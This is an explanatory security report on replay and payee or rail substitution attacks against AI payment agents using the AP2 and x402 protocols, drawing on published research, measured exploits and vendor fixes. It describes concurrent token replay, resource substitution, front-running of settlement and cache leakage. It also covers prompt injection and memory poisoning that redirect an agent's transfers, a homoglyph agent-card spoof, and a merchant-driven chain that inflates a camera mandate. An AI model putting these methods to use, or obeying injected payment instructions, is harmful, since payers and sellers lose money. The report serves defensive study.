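# Token replay and recipient or payment-rail substitution against AI payment agents

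## How does an AI agent pay, and where do replay and substitution enter?

An AI payment agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that can start or complete payments for a person or firm without the owner approving each one. It pays by presenting an authorisation token, a data object that permits a payment. Examples include a card token restricted to one shop, a signed message that transfers digital currency, and a mandate, which is a signed statement of what the agent may buy or pay within stated limits.

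These tokens can be misused in three ways. In a replay, someone reuses a token after it has served its purpose or in a context it was not issued for. Recipient substitution sends a payment to a payee the payer did not intend. Rail substitution uses authority given for one rail to pay over another. A rail is the system that carries a payment, such as a card network, an instant bank transfer scheme or a blockchain. None of these misuses requires a forged signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved certain values, but not whether that approval has been used before or where the values came from.

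*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents over blockchains, divides a payment into four stages. During discovery, the agent finds something to buy and forms an intention to pay. Authorisation checks that intention against the owner's rules, execution moves the money, and accounting links the payment to what the owner wanted. Payee and rail substitution mostly enter during discovery, while the agent is collecting the details it will later sign. Replay enters during execution, once a finished token is being sent to the bank or blockchain.

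### The parties and the fields of a payment

Most agent payments involve five parties. The payer owns the money, and the agent acts for the payer. The merchant sells something and expects the money in return. A processor checks the payment and passes it on; in x402, a web payment protocol, the processor is called a facilitator. A bank or a blockchain ledger then changes the balances. The settlement point is the component that changes a balance or releases a payment to its rail. A check at any earlier component can go out of date before the money moves.

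The same example illustrates all the attacks and defences. A firm authorises its agent to pay 150.00 EUR to a supplier, vendor-441, by SEPA Instant, the European scheme for euro bank transfers that arrive within seconds. A complete description of that payment has eight fields.

| Field | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | whose money moves | the firm's euro account |
| Amount | how much | 150.00 |
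| Currency | in which unit | EUR |
| Payee | who receives it | vendor-441 |
| Rail | which system carries it | SEPA Instant |
| Purpose | what the money is for | one invoice from vendor-441 |
| Nonce | which authorisation this is | a random value, used for nothing else |
| Expiry | how long the authority lasts | until the end of the day |

The attacks would change the outcome as follows:

- Replay: the same token goes through twice, and the firm pays 300.00 EUR for one invoice.
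- Recipient substitution: 150.00 EUR leaves by SEPA Instant for an account that does not belong to vendor-441.
- Rail substitution: 150.00 EUR goes out by card or as digital currency, although the firm allowed only SEPA Instant.

Banks send money to account numbers, so some component has to look up which account belongs to the label "vendor-441". An attacker who changes the result of that lookup redirects the money while the payee's name stays correct on every document. Changing the payment rail forces a new lookup, because a bank account number can't be used on a blockchain, so a rail substitution often gives the attacker a chance to substitute the recipient too.

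### Signatures, hashes, nonces and keys

A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. An exact copy of the message and its signature still passes the check, which makes replay possible.

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. An instruction digest is a hash of a payment's important fields, so it no longer matches if someone replaces the payee vendor-441 with another. Protocols also include the hash of one document in another, which ties a payment approval to exactly one order.

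Two further devices, nonces and idempotency keys, catch different kinds of repetition. A nonce is a value that the verifier should accept only once, so the verifier records it and refuses it the second time. An idempotency key is a label sent with a request so that the server does not carry out a retry as a new request. If the agent pays the invoice from vendor-441, receives no answer, and signs a new authorisation with a new nonce, the nonce check passes because the second token is new. Only an idempotency key that stays the same across both attempts lets the server detect that the firm is about to pay the invoice twice.

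Tokens also differ in who can use them. Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it. A token tied to its holder's key contains a public key, and the verifier accepts the token only with a fresh signature from the matching private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. This does not protect against the agent that holds the key, or against an attacker who controls that agent. Restricting a token in this way is called binding. A token can also be bound to other stated values, such as one payee, amount, rail or request, and is then valid only for those values.

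### A purchase under AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2, with support for cards first and real-time bank transfers planned for later. The SEPA Instant example therefore illustrates the design of AP2 mandates rather than a payment that AP2's initial version supports.

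AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and makes the purchase. The credential provider holds the owner's means of payment and releases it in a restricted form. The merchant and the merchant's payment processor do their usual jobs. The trusted surface is a screen where the owner reads and approves what the agent proposes, and it must run on deterministic code without a language model. One company may fill several or all of these roles.

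There are two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these goods. A payment mandate shows the credential provider, the card network and the processor that the agent may pay for them. Each can be open, setting limits for a purchase still to come, or closed, approving one finished order. When the owner is absent, the purchase runs through the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

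1. The owner sets a task, and the shopping agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. The trusted surface displays the limits, authenticates the owner (by fingerprint, for instance) and signs both mandates with the owner's key. The signed text includes the agent's public key, which ties the mandates to that agent, and the payment mandate contains a hash of the checkout mandate.
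3. The owner leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant returns a signed checkout, its own statement of what it is selling and at what price.
4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that cart and signs them with its own key. A hash of the merchant's checkout links the two, and a second hash links each closed mandate to its open one.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, which verifies them and creates a payment token. The card network may supply a credential limited to this purchase.
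6. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant. The merchant compares them with the current cart and with the owner's limits, then starts the payment.
7. The merchant's processor verifies the payment mandates and their link to the checkout. Signed receipts go back to the agent, and the credential provider and network receive the payment receipt as well.

When the owner is present, the trusted surface shows the finished cart and signs the closed mandates directly. If the owner is absent, a merchant or credential provider can return an error that brings the owner back to approve the order.

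AP2's closed *Payment Mandate* covers most of the eight fields. It requires the payee, the amount with its currency, the payment instrument and the hash of the checkout, while expiry is optional. The hash stands in for the purpose. The rail has no field of its own and is inferred from the type of instrument, which in the samples can be a card or UPI, India's instant transfer system. The samples describe a payee by an identifier, a name and a website, so another party has to look up the actual account.

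The open mandate can limit payees, payment instruments, dates, the amount of each payment and the total budget. Its documentation is inconsistent about units, because the schema for an amount range specifies whole cents, so that 150.00 EUR would be 15000, but the example beside it gives a maximum of 100.50. An implementer who follows the schema and one who follows the example could enforce limits that differ by a factor of 100.

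Replay and substitution could both enter through the open mandate. Because it exists before any order does, an agent could close it twice for two different carts. AP2 forbids the agent to present a second closed mandate until it holds a receipt rejecting the first. An open payment mandate that sets an amount range but lists no payees would let the agent choose the payee, and one that lists no payment instruments would let it choose the rail.

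### An x402 payment

x402 takes its name from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web's request protocol, HTTP, reserved in the 1990s and which then lay idle. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency company, put the code to work in May 2025. A server can now quote a price in reply to a request, and an agent can pay it without opening an account. The money is usually USDC, a digital token pegged to the US dollar.

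The newest count of these payments, from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, is more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase runs. Grigera Naón reported it in October in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026). FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), citing the same research, puts the total across all chains at more than 165 million payments, worth over 50 million dollars. It reports that about 87 per cent of the payments were for between 0.01 and 10 US cents, and that the largest category of purchase was the use of other AI models. The mean payment across all chains was about 30 cents, so a minority of larger payments probably accounts for most of the money.

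*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of x402, cites about 130 million payments across all chains by May 2026 and notes that monthly volume had fallen since a peak in late 2025. It puts Base's share at 54 per cent, against more than 80 per cent in the Chainalysis totals, so the two counts evidently do not measure quite the same thing. The typical payment is tiny in both counts. A single replay would gain an attacker only a few cents, so the risk comes from automated replays repeated many times.

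Coinbase's *How x402 Works* sets out eleven steps from request to delivery. The agent, as the client, sends an ordinary web request for something that costs money. The server answers with status 402 and a header containing its payment terms. Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* shows a decoded exchange in which an agent buys one word-frequency count from a text tool. In that example, the server's terms specify the network (a test version of Base), the token (USDC), the address to pay, a time limit of 60 seconds and an amount of 1,100 units, or about a tenth of a US cent.

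The agent's wallet then signs a payment on those terms, and the agent sends the same request again with the signed payment in a header. The server can check the payment itself, but usually asks a facilitator to do it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that supports x402, distinguishes "verify", which confirms that the payment is valid, from "settle", which submits it to the blockchain. The facilitator never holds funds. In Coinbase's sequence, the server begins work on the request after verification, triggers settlement, waits for the blockchain to confirm the transfer, and only then delivers the result with a receipt.

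Some sellers don't wait for settlement. Ling and colleagues explain that x402 deliberately separates verification from settlement for speed, and that a server may prepare the resource before or during settlement. Until settlement, the blockchain has no record that anyone has used the token, so a second request with the same token can also pass verification unless the server keeps its own record.

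What exactly has the payer signed? x402's *Exact*, the documentation for fixed-price payments, gives a signed token transfer as the default method wherever the token supports it, as USDC does. Ethereum's *ERC-3009*, the standard that defines such transfers, has the payer sign this digest:

`digest = Keccak256(0x1901 ‖ domain separator ‖ Keccak256(type hash, from, to, value, validAfter, validBefore, nonce))`

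Keccak256 is a hash function, the double bar joins two pieces of data, and the type hash identifies the kind of message. The remaining inputs are the substance of the payment:

- `from` and `to`, the addresses of payer and payee
- `value`, the amount
- `validAfter` and `validBefore`, the period in which the transfer may happen
- `nonce`, a random 32-byte value
- the domain separator, which contains the address of the token's contract and the number of the blockchain

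The last item fixes both the currency and the rail, so a signature for USDC on Base fails on any other chain. The token's contract (the program on the blockchain that keeps its balances) settles the payment. It rejects a nonce it has already recorded, and otherwise records the nonce and moves the money in one operation.

The signature does not cover the resource being bought. In the Agentic AI Foundation's exchange, the address of the text tool is sent in the same message as the payment, but outside the signed part. Ling and colleagues call the result a "floating authorization." Someone can detach a payment for one item and attach it to a request for another item at the same price from the same seller. The signature does not prevent this, so whether it works depends on the seller's software.

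This omission determines who bears the loss. The blockchain will not move the payer's money twice on one nonce, and nobody can redirect a signed transfer, since the signature covers the payee. These protections do not extend to the access that the payment buys. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes the payment header as a bearer-style capability that an intermediary can replay or cache, and reports 248 deliveries from a live service for one payment. The seller bears the loss from such replay. The payer is at risk before signing, because the agent copies the payee's address and the network from the server's reply. If an attacker has tampered with that reply, the agent may sign a valid transfer to the wrong payee. The x402 documentation shows one seller offering the same weather data on two blockchains with a different address on each, so an agent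 that chooses a rail also chooses an address.

### Why agents sharpen old problems

Double charges and redirected invoices long predate AI, but agents change how often the conditions for them arise, starting with retries. Software usually retries when it receives no answer, and in x402 a second request is part of every normal purchase. Polygon, another blockchain that supports the protocol, describes the client as retrying with the payment attached. A lost reply looks the same to the agent whether the payment failed or succeeded. An agent with a task to finish may sign a new authorisation within seconds, where a person might check the bank statement before paying again.

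Agents also work on many tasks at once. ERC-3009 uses random nonces because sequential ones would make simultaneous payments collide and fail. Those collisions could also have stopped a duplicate payment by accident. With random nonces, if two copies of the firm's agent both pick up the invoice from vendor-441, each can sign a valid payment, and a contract or bank that checks only nonces won't detect that both pay the same invoice.

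Tokens also pass through more systems. Agents commonly call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software, and x402 payments can travel inside those calls or in the web headers around them. The Agentic AI Foundation presents readable headers as useful to companies, whose gateways can read prices and enforce budgets without opening the message body. The headers use base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. A gateway that reads the terms can also read the signed payment, and a careless logging rule would store a copy. How useful that copy is to an attacker depends on whether the token is a bearer token and whether the verifier keeps a record of what it has already accepted.

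Finally, an agent takes payment details from text that strangers write. An invoice, a web page or a tool's reply may contain a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants so that the model follows it as an instruction. An attacker might use one to tell the firm's agent that vendor-441 has changed banks or now accepts only digital currency. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. Yet AP2 makes the shopping agent, itself a potential attacker, responsible for obeying the rule against closing one open mandate twice. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to.

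## How can one payment authorisation be used more than once?

In x402, a single token both moves money on a blockchain and unlocks something on the seller's server. The blockchain and the server keep separate records, so the seller can lose goods to a token that has already been used to pay, and the payer can lose money on a token that the server rejected.

| What happens | Usual result | Who loses |
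|---|---|---|
| A buyer sends the same paid request many times | The blockchain settles once, and the server delivers several times | The seller |
| A buyer attaches the token to a different purchase | The seller receives the right sum for the wrong item | The seller |
| An outsider copies the token from a log or from traffic | The outsider takes the goods, or settles the payment before the seller can | The payer or the seller |
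| An agent retries honestly after a lost reply | A newly signed token pays again; an exact repeat brings a refusal or a second delivery | The payer or the seller |

The nonce check stops a fixed-price token from debiting the payer twice, but a second token signed for the same purchase can still debit the payer again. Some tokens are spending caps, which allow many debits by design.

### Verification does not reserve the money

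Card payments have two steps. When a shop authorises a card, the bank places a hold on the money, and the shop collects it later. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, note that x402 has two similar steps but does not guarantee the money in this way. They tested 15 facilitators that together handle 99 per cent of the x402 transactions they observed.

Verification should check the signature, the payer's balance and whether the nonce is unused, but it does not set money aside or mark the nonce as taken. With twenty copies of one token, the sequence runs as follows:

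1. A buyer signs one payment and sends it in twenty simultaneous requests.
2. The server passes each copy to the facilitator. Nothing has settled yet, so the blockchain still shows the nonce as unused, and all twenty copies pass.
3. The server does the work twenty times. If it releases its results at this point, the buyer already has twenty of them.
4. The facilitator submits the payments. The token's contract accepts the first, records the nonce and rejects the other nineteen.

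The payer pays only once, but the nineteen rejections come after the server has sent the data, which the seller cannot take back.

A seller avoids most of this by waiting for settlement before delivering, as in Coinbase's sequence. A looser guide from Solana, a blockchain that carries a large share of x402 payments, has the server fulfil a request "only after verification succeeds", so a developer could follow it and still deliver before any money has moved.

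Many sellers rely on software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code for adding x402 to a server. Wang and colleagues found that none of Coinbase's seven official server SDKs could undo work after a failed settlement. An early version of the SDK for Flask, a Python web framework, released the resource straight after verification. Ling and colleagues found that the Flask code also skipped settlement whenever the server answered with a redirect, a common way of sending a buyer to a stored file, so the buyer got the file without paying. Because the nonce stayed unused, the same token would remain valid until it expired. The other eight official adapters they checked did not have this fault.

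Waiting for settlement helps only if the facilitator reports settlement correctly. At one of the 15 facilitators, Wang and colleagues could resubmit a payment that had already succeeded and have it accepted again. The facilitator did not tie each settlement request to a specific verification, so a seller could mistake its response to a repeated request for confirmation of a new payment. The researchers confirmed the flaw against a shop they ran themselves, and the facilitator's operator was working on a fix when they published.

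The gap can also cost a seller money without any replay. The 15 facilitators accepted tokens with as little as three to seven seconds of validity left. If the server's work takes longer than that, the token expires before settlement, and a seller who has already delivered goes unpaid.

### How many deliveries can one payment buy?

A buyer can receive several deliveries for one payment authorisation if the seller's software doesn't record which payments have been used. Li and colleagues replayed one payment up to 50 times against their own test server, with a local blockchain settling the transfers. When the server kept no record of used payments, it delivered once for every copy, even at 50 copies. When it recorded each payment's identifier, the duplicate deliveries stopped. The blockchain accepted only one settlement in either case.

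Two independently written SDKs showed the same one-for-one pattern, in which each copy of a payment authorisation brought one delivery. The Python SDK finished streaming the paid response before it called for settlement. The Rust SDK had two modes, so a seller's exposure depended on a single setting. In "optimistic" mode, it started settlement in the background and responded immediately, and 50 copies again brought 50 deliveries. In "pessimistic" mode, it settled first and delivered only once.

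Li and colleagues got the 248 deliveries mentioned earlier by sending 1,000 simultaneous copies of one payment to a public service they had not built. Each request cost 0.1 US cents, so the buyer received about 25 cents' worth of service for the price of one request. The service ran on Base Sepolia, a test network whose money has no value, so the experiment shows a flaw in deployed code rather than a real loss. The 248 deliveries came from the strongest round and are not typical. The researchers inferred from a balance change that only one payment had settled, so they could have missed a transfer that arrived after they stopped watching.

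Ling and colleagues ran a smaller test with real money. They set up their own shop on Base and used Coinbase's hosted facilitator. In each of 50 rounds, they sent 20 simultaneous requests using the same payment. The shop delivered twice for a single settlement in three rounds (6 per cent), and never more than twice. With so few successes, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly lie between about 2 and 16 per cent.

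These two results can't be averaged into a typical rate, because one test used bursts fifty times larger than the other, against different server code. Both show that duplicate delivery can happen even when the nonce check works, and the larger test shows how much duplication is possible when the server has no defence of its own.

The wider survey by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence for most of its cases. They fully confirmed free access at two of the 15 facilitators. One allowed the replay described above, and the other approved payments from buyers who lacked the money. They rated ten more as high risk because a payment could pass verification there and then fail to settle. Whether a buyer could profit at those ten depends on when each seller delivers, and the researchers did not test other people's shops.

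Even a server that keeps a record of payments can miss a repeat if it stores only the exact bytes of each payment header. Li and colleagues point out that two headers can carry the same payment but differ in spacing or field order. The server would then treat the second as new.

One payment can also give many visitors access to paid content without anyone reusing the token. Web servers often sit behind a cache, which stores responses and returns them to later visitors. Li and colleagues made one paid request through nginx, a widely used web server, with caching on and no instruction against storing the response. All 1,000 unpaid requests that followed received the paid content. When the seller's response included that instruction, none did. A record of used nonces would not have blocked the unpaid requests, because the cache answers them without passing them to the seller's server.

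### Paying for one item and taking another

Ling and colleagues tested the effect of leaving the item out of the signature by signing a payment for one resource and presenting it for another at the same price. The payment gave access to the second resource in all 100 rounds.

The x402 specification leaves it to the SDK to match a payment to an item. Ling and colleagues examined Coinbase's four official SDKs and found that none did so soundly, for different reasons:

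- The TypeScript and Python code compared the network and the payment scheme, but not the resource.
- The Java code did compare the resource, but it read the resource's name from a part of the message that the signature does not cover. A buyer could simply edit the name.
- The Go code left the whole check to the facilitator, which has no information about which item the buyer requested.

Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion from partly different code. None of the three SDKs they audited tied a payment to a specific resource, and on one public test service a payment for one resource also gave access to three others.

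If the buyer uses the token only once, the seller still receives the full price, and the harm is that the buyer gets around the seller's rules. In an example from Ling and colleagues, a buyer pays for an item in stock and obtains one marked as sold out. A buyer might likewise pay for a public resource and open one that requires an identity check, or pay for a lightly restricted service and get extra calls to one with a strict usage limit. The substitution hardly matters for a shop that sells interchangeable weather readings at one price.

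Simultaneous requests make this problem more costly for the seller. When Ling and colleagues requested the two resources at the same time with one signed payment, 48 per cent of trials delivered the wrong resource and 6 per cent delivered both. In that 6 per cent, the seller lost a sale as well as control over what it sold.

### How much of the market is exposed?

On 7 June 2026, Ling and colleagues read through Coinbase's public directory of x402 services, which listed 24,875 resources from 915 merchants on 868 hosts (a host is roughly one website). Of those merchants, 99.6 per cent offered only fixed-price payments, whose signatures don't specify which resource is being paid for. On 331 hosts, or 38 per cent, at least two resources had the same price. The typical group of equally priced resources had three members and the largest had 178. On 91 hosts, one signature could in principle open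 at least ten resources.

These figures count configurations in which substitution could work, not successful attacks. A seller may have added its own check that a payment matches the item, which a directory entry would not show. The resources may also be so alike that nobody gains by swapping them. The researchers did not try the attack on the listed services because that would have meant taking goods from strangers.

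The directory also represents the market imperfectly. One aggregator accounted for 59 per cent of its entries, so the researchers counted hosts and merchants instead. Only 6.9 per cent of the merchants actively receiving payments on Base appeared in it. The 38 per cent is therefore a share of listed hosts, not of x402 payments as a whole.

Blockchain records also do not show how often servers deliver twice on one authorisation, because a duplicate delivery happens on the seller's server and leaves at most a failed settlement on the blockchain. Ling and colleagues found no duplicate nonces in the settlement record, but the token's contract makes duplicates impossible there, so their absence does not indicate how often servers delivered twice.

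Wang and colleagues counted 1.86 million failed settlements on Base between October and December 2025, about 2 per cent of all attempts. In more than half of these, the contract rejected the payment because the payer's authorisation had already been used or cancelled. Those 1,047,753 rejections came from only 57 senders, and the ten busiest accounted for 76 per cent.

The researchers consider this pattern consistent with automated replay by a small group, but say retries or batch processing could also produce it. The concentration means less if "sender" refers to the account that submitted the transaction rather than to the payer, because a few facilitators submit nearly all x402 payments. Ling and colleagues report a failure rate of only about 0.02 per cent, a hundredth of the other figure. The two teams examined different sets of transactions, and a facilitator that checks again before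 submitting would keep most payments that would fail off the blockchain. Neither rate measures how much sellers have given away.

Facilitators lose money on failed settlements because they still pay the network fee. Wang and colleagues put this loss at about 5,800 dollars across Base and Solana, which is small compared with the 202,000 dollars in fees for all the settlements they studied.

### Spending caps and repeated debits

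Some purchases have no fixed price in advance. A seller of AI model output, for instance, may charge by the length of an answer the model has not yet written. x402 handles such cases with a scheme called "upto", in which the buyer signs a maximum and the seller deducts the actual cost afterwards.

Ling and colleagues found that these deductions carried no nonce of their own, so anyone holding the authorisation could present it repeatedly until the allowance ran out. The replay worked in all ten trials. With a cap of 1.00 USD and a price of 0.01 USD per call, one intended call leaves room for up to 99 more. The cap limits the loss but does not distinguish wanted calls from unwanted ones. If a stranger copied the authorisation, the extra calls would come out of the payer's allowance, which could mean losing 99 cents on a purchase meant to cost one cent.

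The seller can also lose money, and the loss can exceed the cap. Verification under this scheme checks only whether the remaining allowance exceeds a small minimum. Ling and colleagues tested an AI service run by Thirdweb, a company that makes blockchain tools for developers. They set an allowance of one cent and sent 50 requests at once. All 50 passed because each check read the same unspent allowance, and the service delivered output worth about 4.7 cents. Only four payments settled, for about a tenth of a cent in total, so the seller collected roughly 2 per cent of what it was owed.

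A buyer could also reuse an authorisation without a race, by sending a single long request. If the answer costs more than the allowance, the settlement fails and the allowance is not reduced. The buyer keeps the answer and can use the authorisation again until it expires, by default after 24 hours.

Few services currently accept such caps. The June census found 39, from eight merchants, and the researchers confirmed that 16 were live. Most of those 16 belonged to a merchant selling AI model output, where each request can use a lot of computing.

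### When an outsider settles the payment

A copied token can harm the payer even if the thief never receives any goods. x402's fixed-price scheme uses a signed transfer that anyone can submit to the blockchain, including a facilitator acting for the seller or a stranger. ERC-3009 also has a form that only the payee can submit, and the standard recommends it when another program handles the transfer. x402 does not use this form because a facilitator is normally not the payee.

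Li and colleagues tested the consequence on a public service on the Base test network. They took the signed payment from a request and submitted it themselves before the service could. The transfer succeeded, moving the correct amount, 0.0001 test USDC, from the payer to the correct seller. When the service tried to settle the same payment, the contract rejected the used nonce, and the service returned status 402 and delivered nothing.

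The outsider gains no money from this, since the signature fixes the payee. Li and colleagues estimate that the attack costs about one cent in network fees, more than many x402 purchases are worth. It therefore makes sense mainly as sabotage. The payer could lose more if the agent misreads the refusal. Status 402 is also the signal that starts an ordinary purchase, so the agent may respond by signing another payment.

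x402's fixed-price contract for Permit2, a separate system for approving token transfers by signature, had the same weakness. An unrelated account could settle a payment through the contract, and the proper party's later attempt failed. The corresponding contract for spending caps did check who submitted the payment.

The outsider first needs a copy of the token. Encryption hides it from someone watching the network, and Ling and colleagues point out that the blockchains in question have no public queue of pending payments to watch. The outsider would therefore have to get the token from a gateway that handles the decrypted request or a log that records it. A token copied from an old log is usually useless for a fixed-price payment because it will have expired, but one that authorises spending up to a cap may stay useful for a day.

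### Retries and production reports

Some of the clearest evidence comes from ordinary users rather than attackers. Ling and colleagues cite issue 1062 in x402's public code repository, which reports payments on Base timing out. If a facilitator's time limit is shorter than the blockchain's confirmation time, it reports a failure while the payment is still pending. The payment then goes through, but the seller has already recorded it as failed. In *x402 Payment Timeouts*, the developer mkmkkkkk writes that the buyer sees the payment confirmed on the blockchain and the money gone from the wallet, but the server still returns 402 and withholds the data.

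An agent in that position could resend the same token, which the contract will reject, or send a new one, which would pay twice. In an invented example log from the makers of x402trace, a tool for matching payments with server records, settlement succeeds, the seller's system times out and the user pays again.

Issue 1805 describes the opposite failure. According to Ling and colleagues, a user sent five simultaneous requests and four came back with the same proof of settlement, which matches the duplicate delivery they had produced in their own tests. After a third report, issue 1065, a Coinbase contributor acknowledged two bugs in the company's wallet code that could put invalid signatures on the blockchain when an agent signed several payments at once. These reports show that such failures occur outside laboratories, but not how often.

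A seller's check against token reuse can also block a legitimate retry. In *Show Me Your Settlement State Machine*, the newsletter writer insumermodel describes this fault in AP2's sample code for x402 purchases made while the owner is absent. The code marks a token as used before asking the payment service to settle. If settlement fails, the code never removes the mark, so it rejects the buyer's retry. In the reported case, no money moved, but the buyer could not complete the purchase with that token.

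The firm's agent will eventually pay vendor-441 twice if it treats every error as "not paid", but treating every error as "paid" will leave some invoices unpaid.

### Fixes since the reports

Vendors have repaired several of these faults, most clearly on Solana. In March 2026, x402's maintainers added a cache that stores Solana payments for 120 seconds while they are being settled, so that facilitators can detect duplicates. GitLab's *x402 SDK Security Advisory* (2026), published the next day, covers a vulnerability for sellers who accept Solana payments through a facilitator running outdated software. The advisory does not describe the flaw, but the timing and the affected software suggest that the cache fixed it.

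Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25884* lists the corrected versions as 2.6.0 of the JavaScript package for Solana, 2.3.0 of the Python package and 2.5.0 of the Go package. Only facilitators have to install them, including sellers who run their own facilitator. Some other software now has similar protection. r402, a Rust kit for x402, guards against duplicate settlement on Solana, and Figment's facilitator has a specific error for a payment whose settlement is already in progress.

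An earlier Solana fix dealt with legitimate payments that looked like repeats. Solana rejects a duplicate transaction sent shortly after the first, and x402's Python package could produce identical transactions for two separate purchases made at the same moment. Aikido's *x402 is vulnerable to Replay Attacks* (2026) reports that version 2.1.0 solved this by adding a random value to each payment. Coinbase also corrected its two signing bugs in February.

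Progress on Base and similar blockchains is harder to establish. Ling and colleagues reported their findings to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026. Their 2026 paper describes the Solana cache as a partial remedy and proposes extending the idea to these other blockchains. Wang and colleagues notified 14 of the 15 operators they tested. By 6 February 2026, Coinbase and two other facilitators, PayAI and Mogami, had confirmed six vulnerabilities between them and fixed some.

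A fix at a large facilitator reaches many sellers at once. Wang and colleagues found that 93 per cent of sellers used only one facilitator, and Ling and colleagues traced 195 of 263 active merchants on Base to a single settlement operator. But the fix does not change a seller's own code, so developer guidance from Avalanche, another blockchain, lists the single-use nonce and the merchant's own tracking of fulfilled payments as separate defences. A seller who delivers before settlement and does not track fulfilled payments can still give goods away, even if the facilitator handles the payment carefully.

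## How can a payment meant for one recipient reach another?

A replayed token still pays the seller it names, whereas recipient substitution sends the money to someone else. A signature can expose the substitution, depending on when the attacker changes the recipient. Suppose again that the firm wants its agent to pay 150.00 EUR to vendor-441.

| When the switch happens | What the attacker changes | Signatures that still verify | What could expose it |
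|---|---|---|---|
| Before approval | The payee or seller that the agent proposes | All of them, because the owner or agent signs for the wrong payee | An earlier limit on payees, or an owner who notices the name |
| After approval, inside the signed text | The payee field | None that covers the field | Any verifier that checks the signature |
| Around the time of approval, outside the signed text | The approval screen, or the account behind the payee's name | All of them | Comparing the screen with the signed text, or the name with the account |
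| At settlement | The merchant that presents the token | The owner's, the agent's and the original merchant's | A processor that checks which merchant and order the token belongs to |

Invoice fraud by email is the oldest of these substitutions. A criminal poses as a supplier, often from a hijacked mailbox, and tells the customer that the supplier has changed banks. An employee then approves a transfer to the wrong account. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2024 lists about $2.77 billion in reported losses from business email compromise, which includes this fraud. The bank's login and approval checks can all work correctly without stopping the transfer, because an authorized employee approved the payment.

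### False payees before approval

An AI agent can act on the same message without any employee reading it. *AI Agents in Cryptoland* (2025) describes experiments on ElizaOS, a framework for building agents that can send digital currency. Injected text triggered unauthorised transfers, and protective instructions in the prompt did not prevent the attacks. The attacker could also plant the text in memory shared by several agents. If the firm's agents stored a false bank account for vendor-441, they could send payment for every later invoice to that account, even after the original message was gone.

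The attacker can also pose as the merchant. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to AP2 v0.2 and demonstrated five attacks on their own testbed. One begins while the agent is still looking for a seller and requests an "agent card", a published description of another agent's address and abilities. An attacker on the network path answers first, with a card whose AP2 protocol identifier differs from the official one only in having the digit 1 in place of the letter l.

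If the agent compares the identifiers loosely, it accepts the card and connects to the attacker's address. The attacker's system supports only AP2 v0.1, so the purchase also loses the replay protections that v0.2 added. Every later signature check passes because the agent has dealt with the attacker from the start. An agent that required an exact match would have dropped the connection.

### How a 50-dollar camera gets an 80-dollar limit

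In their most detailed demonstration, Aviv and colleagues start with an honest request and end with a mandate that allows a higher price and any payee. The shopping agent consists of several specialised sub-agents, and one of them compares each draft mandate with what the user asked for. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The user asks for one camera at no more than 50 USD. The checking sub-agent has instructions to raise an alarm if a draft exceeds the user's limit or omits a restriction the user requested.
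2. A software release changes only that sub-agent's prompt. It now accepts departures from the request that the surrounding information seems to justify.
3. The merchant's catalogue states that a 50-dollar purchase may need authority for up to 80 dollars and that the payee will be settled at checkout. The merchant's price tool returns a range of 50 to 80 dollars and no payee.
4. The agent's software turns that reply into an open payment mandate with a minimum of 5,000 cents and a maximum of 8,000. Because the reply contains no payee, the mandate contains no payee restriction. The checking sub-agent accepts the merchant's explanation and stays silent.
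5. The trusted surface presents the 80-dollar ceiling and the unrestricted payee as room for checkout costs. The user sees no warning and approves.
6. After the user has left, the merchant issues a signed checkout for the same camera at 80 dollars. The agent signs the matching closed mandates.

Every signature in the result is valid, and 80 dollars is within the limit the user signed. The hashes that link the mandates to the merchant's checkout also match, because they connect the payment to an order that does cost 80 dollars.

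In the demonstration, the merchant the agent was already dealing with overcharges by 30 dollars, and no third party is paid. But without the payee restriction, the payment limits would no longer stop a payment to a third party. A different seller with its own signed checkout could therefore be paid, unless the checkout mandate restricted the merchants.

Aviv and colleagues describe the attack as a chain of failures that breaks if any one of them is missing. The merchant controls its catalogue and its price tool, but not the software release that weakened the buyer's agent, so it would have to influence that release or find an agent whose instructions had already drifted. The user also saw the higher ceiling and could have refused it.

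They do not estimate how likely any link is. Their scores measure severity on a scale from 0 to 10, combining two ratings. One is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard measure of how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much harm follows. The other adds up ten features of AI agents that can make an attack worse, such as autonomy and unpredictable behaviour. A factor of 0.97 reflects the fact that the attacks exist as demonstrations rather than as known crimes. For misleading text that reaches an agent before signing, as in the merchant's catalogue, the calculation is:

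`severity = 0.97 × (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 = 7.2`

Eight of the 48 threats score at least 7.0, where the "high" band starts, in one or more of the system layouts that Aviv and colleagues considered. The scores are for systems with no defences in place. Eight outside raters later applied the same scale to a sample of the threats and chose the original band in 111 of 120 ratings. This suggests that other people can use the scale consistently, but it doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed, because the ratings measure only severity.

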